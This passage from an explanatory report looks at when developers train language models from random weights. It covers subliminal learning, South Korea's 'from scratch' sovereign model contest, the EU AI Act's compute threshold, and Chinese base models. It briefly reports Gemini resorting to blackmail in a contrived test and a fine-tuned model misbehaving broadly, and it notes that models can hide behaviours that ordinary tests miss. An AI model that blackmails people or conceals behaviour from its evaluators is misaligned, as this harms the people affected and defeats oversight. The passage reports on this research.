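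*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from fine-tuning with LoRA's low-rank matrices. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026) disputes this. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights.

In Lee and colleagues' method, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every token, which gives it much more information than a list of numbers would. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes transfer as expected in that case. When Tang and colleagues distilled token probabilities, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In their comparison, sharing starting weights and data gave no consistent advantage.

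This is consistent with the result on Korean. Learning a preference for bears takes only a slight shift in a few probabilities, while learning a language takes a great deal of information, and the outputs of a teacher whose Korean has been suppressed contain very little of it. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed the names of animals from the tokens used for training, which means that much of it had come from probabilities that directly showed the preference. Distillation into fresh weights may therefore be better at removing a body of knowledge than a bias. However, Tang and colleagues studied only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models. Some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models also came after training that had damaged the student's language.

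Something similar seems to happen in a commercial model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two of Gemini's traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written its instruction-tuning answers. Removing some small sets of prompts and their answers left the traits in place, but keeping the prompts and having another model answer them got rid of the traits. The new answers may have taught better behaviour as well as replacing the bad examples. Either way, a model trained from random weights can still pick up some of another model's habits if it is later trained on that model's answers, and deleting the obviously bad examples may not prevent this.

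## When do rules, ownership or research design call for random weights?

Some developers start from random weights because they need to make a specific claim about a model's history. A government may want proof that its own companies can train a model from scratch, or a historian may need a model that has never read about the First World War. Continuing to train an existing model can't meet either need, because it doesn't change how that model was trained before.

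### South Korea's national model project

In June 2025, the South Korean government announced a contest to build a domestic foundation model, a general model that other organisations can adapt. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's total budget for the contest at about $350 million. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It gave them computing power and data, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left.

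The models had to be made "from scratch". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, the call for proposals required domestic development from design through pretraining, with no licensing problems with anyone else's model. Digital Today reports that a fine-tuned foreign model did not count. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry wanted evidence of random initialisation and a complete record of the training. But a ministry official admitted in early January 2026 that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch".

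### What similar weights can prove

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from China's Zhipu AI. His evidence came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a network, then multiplies each by a learned weight. In some parts of the two models, these weights had a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent.

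Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

Most weights start at random values around zero, so two unrelated lists of them have a similarity close to zero. LayerNorm weights are an exception. They normally all start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated lists both have mean m and standard deviation s, their similarity is about

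m² / (m² + s²)

When s is 18 per cent of m, this comes to 0.969, almost exactly the figure Ko reported. Two models that share only their general design could easily produce such a figure.

A better measure for these weights is the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean before comparing them and so should be near zero for unrelated models. Upstage ran this test too, and KoreaTechDesk reports that it showed no overlap. (The site also reports that only 0.0004 per cent of Solar's weights matched the Chinese model's. That would be 400,000 out of 100 billion, about as many as two LayerNorm lists of 4,096 in each of 50 layers. It is probably the share of weights that Ko compared, not a count of matches.)

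By contrast, a cosine similarity of 0.968 between the large weight matrices would have been overwhelming evidence of copying, because two unrelated matrices of 16 million weights each typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.00025 of zero.

Low similarity between two models' weights proves much less than high similarity, because someone who copied a model could change its weights without changing its outputs. They could shuffle the order of its units, or multiply the LayerNorm weights into the next matrix and reset them to 1. Long retraining can also hide a model's origin, as it did in Ash and Adams' image models.

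So Upstage needed its training record to show that the model had started from random weights. At a public session on 2 January, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented logs, checkpoints and loss curves. The loss began high and fell gradually, whereas a run that starts from trained weights normally begins with a low loss. These were the company's own records, so a sceptic could still ask for more evidence, for example by having Upstage load one checkpoint and repeat the next stretch of training to see whether it produces the next checkpoint. Ko didn't ask for more evidence. He apologised the next day, and The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* quotes him as saying that he had gone public before checking further.

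### Naver's borrowed encoders

The evidence against Naver Cloud was stronger. Its model used encoders, separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers the language model can use. The vision encoder's weights closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen on both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, and Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder.

Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model to the brain, and said it could replace the encoder with its own. Critics replied that the encoder made up about 12 per cent of the model's weights and helped determine which parts of an image mattered.

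On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver and the last-placed team, NC AI. In the briefing published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry explained that a team had to initialise the weights and then train them itself. It accepted that developers often use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had kept the borrowed weights frozen.

It is unclear from the ministry's answer whether further training of the same encoder would have been enough. Kan and colleagues report a stricter rule, under which even auxiliary parts must start from newly initialised weights. They say the government settled on this rule only after the teams had submitted their models, which seems unfair to Naver. The ministry promised that scores in later rounds would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself.

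The ministry's stated reason was that teams shouldn't free-ride on other people's training experience. A model made by continued pretraining can't meet that aim, because even high scores don't show whether the team could have produced the base model.

### The second round

The ministry gave the empty place to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people. On 18 August 2026, it eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. The decision surprised many people. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Expert judges and test users gave the other 60, and both groups ranked Motif last.

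The experts also checked each model against a minimum standard of independence, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) reports that Motif at first accepted the result, then filed an objection, though it ruled out joining the third round. The ministry plans to choose the final two teams early in 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026).

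Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and conclude that any major country could afford to train a good open model from scratch. Their estimate excludes salaries and data. The government spent about $45 million on data in the first round alone, mostly on material that the teams shared.

### When a modified model counts as new in the EU

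Unlike the Korean rule, which depends on where the weights came from, the European Union's rule depends on how much training a company has added. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

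The threshold dates from July 2025 and appears to still apply. It isn't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

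Suppose a developer continues the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on 100 billion tokens of scientific text. At six operations per weight per token, the base model's 6.08 trillion tokens took

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6.08 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations

A third of the original compute is 8.5 × 10²². Training on the scientific text takes 4.2 × 10²¹, or 1.6 per cent of the original compute, so the developer doesn't become a provider. To exceed the one-third threshold, they would need to train on about 2 trillion tokens.

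If the developer couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A model the size of Olmo 3 would reach the lower threshold after about 800 billion tokens.

Few modifications use close to a third of the base model's training compute, but Composer 2 is an exception. If Cursor's own training really used three times as much compute as the training of the Kimi base, it used nine times the threshold.

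The rule gives developers no reason to start from random weights. If anything, it favours continued pretraining, because a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, while a developer who starts afresh is responsible for the whole model. The rule also depends on who does the training. When the original provider trains its own model further, as DeepSeek did with an extra 6 trillion tokens, the Commission regards the result as the same model.

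Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Training on bad-advice chats made O'Brien, Young and colleagues' model misbehave on unrelated subjects, yet that training must have used a tiny fraction of the model's original compute. The Commission calls for case-by-case assessment, so it might still look at a modification like that.

### Chinese base models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the details. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, run on servers in the United States, for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into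 a larger system could take six months.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove. It adds that a model is harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename it, and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

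The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The remaining concern is the weights themselves, since the model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. More training is a poor way to address this concern, because a model can stop displaying a behavior and still be capable of it.

This is an argument for a base model with a known history, and a developer can often get one without starting from random weights. Olmo 3, for example, comes with its training data. Random weights would also not be enough on their own, because a new model can pick up habits from another model's answers when it trains on them. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that Chinese developers took from American models by collecting those models' outputs.

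The ownership argument is simpler. Open-weight licences are becoming stricter. Kan and colleagues cite Kimi K3, whose licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year to negotiate with Moonshot before offering it. They argue that a country or company can be fully independent only if it pretrains its own model and runs it on its own hardware. They are right about future models, which a foreign developer may choose not to release. But weights that a company has already downloaded keep working, and a new licence usually covers later versions, not copies released under the old one. For many companies, the realistic danger is being stuck with an ageing model.

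### Models trained only on permitted text

Some developers want to promise that a model was trained only on public-domain text or text they had permission to use. They can't promise this if they continue pretraining an ordinary model on licensed text, because the weights still reflect its earlier training text and the model may still reproduce passages from it.

The Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text released in 2025, made a fairly large model of this kind possible. Its creators trained Comma, a seven-billion-weight model, from random initialisation on one trillion tokens, and another version on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, so restricting the text did not severely harm performance, although later Llama models were trained on far more data.

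Once such a checkpoint exists, other developers can continue training it on permitted text and make the same promise, so only the first developer has to start from random weights. The promise is easiest to break in post-training. If another company's model writes the example answers, unlicensed text has indirectly influenced the new model. The promise can also be broken by mistake, because people sometimes upload work they don't own and label it as free to use.

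### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can study what a reader in a given year could have known or predicted by training a model only on text up to that year. The Ranke-4B project (2025) trained models with four billion weights from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off years between 1913 and 1946. Economists have built similar models to test whether news could have predicted share prices, because an ordinary model's training data already shows how those prices moved.

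If a researcher fine-tuned a current model on newspapers from 1913 and it predicted a European war, nobody could tell whether the prediction came from the newspapers or from the model's earlier training. The model might imitate the period's style convincingly and answer that it has no information about 1914, but its outputs wouldn't show what its weights still held, as with Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Unlearning even one fact is hard, and here a researcher would have to remove a century of facts, along with later interpretations of earlier events.

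Continued training does work for moving a model's data cutoff later. A model trained on text up to 1913 can be trained further on text up to 1929, because it contains nothing from after 1929.

Starting from random weights doesn't guarantee a clean cut-off, because old books turn up in modern editions with new introductions and catalogues get dates wrong. One check is to give the model pairs of statements about later years, one true and one equally plausible but false, and see whether it favours the true ones more often than chance. The small amount of old text is a harder problem. Eighty billion tokens is about 1/74 of what Olmo 3 had in pretraining, so if such a model fails to foresee something, the evidence may have been in the text but the model too weak to use it.

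### Studies that vary one ingredient

To learn how one kind of text affects a model, researchers need two models whose training data differs only in that text. Tice and colleagues could compare models trained with and without writing about AI because they trained each one from the start. They could not have made the model without that writing from a published checkpoint.

Allen-Zhu and Li needed random weights because a published model would already have been trained on many differently worded accounts of real people. Even with no training on their invented people, it might have learned to connect facts with a person's name, and the failure they discovered might never have appeared.

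The general problem is that a checkpoint already contains an unknown amount of the ingredient. Let f(n) be a model's score after n documents of the kind a researcher is studying. Training from random weights measures f(n) − f(0). If a checkpoint has already seen a of these documents, continuing it measures

f(a + n) − f(a)

Suppose f(n) = 10 · log₁₀(1 + n/1,000), a made-up curve that flattens as most learning curves do. A million documents raise the score of a model that starts from random weights by 30 points. If the checkpoint has already been trained on a million, the next million add only 3 points, and the researcher might conclude that these documents hardly matter.

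Comparing published models doesn't solve this, because they differ in too many ways. Wang and colleagues, for instance, couldn't tell which part of pretraining made Qwen respond better than Llama to reinforcement learning. Sometimes researchers want to vary the starting weights themselves, as in Tang and colleagues' study of subliminal learning.

The drawback is cost. At the $35,000 per run that Tice and colleagues give, training four versions of a model from three random starts each would cost $420,000. Researchers therefore tend either to train each version only once, so they can't tell a small effect from chance, or to use small models, whose results may not carry over to large ones.

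Researchers can use less compute if their question concerns only late training. They train one model on 90 per cent of the tokens, save a checkpoint before the ingredient being tested appears, and run four versions of the last 10 per cent from there. This takes 1.3 times the compute of a single run instead of four times, but it can't show what the ingredient would have done at the beginning. Some questions don't require training from random weights at all. Cursor could test continued pretraining on three copies of a published Qwen model because it wanted to know what more training would do to a model that was already trained.
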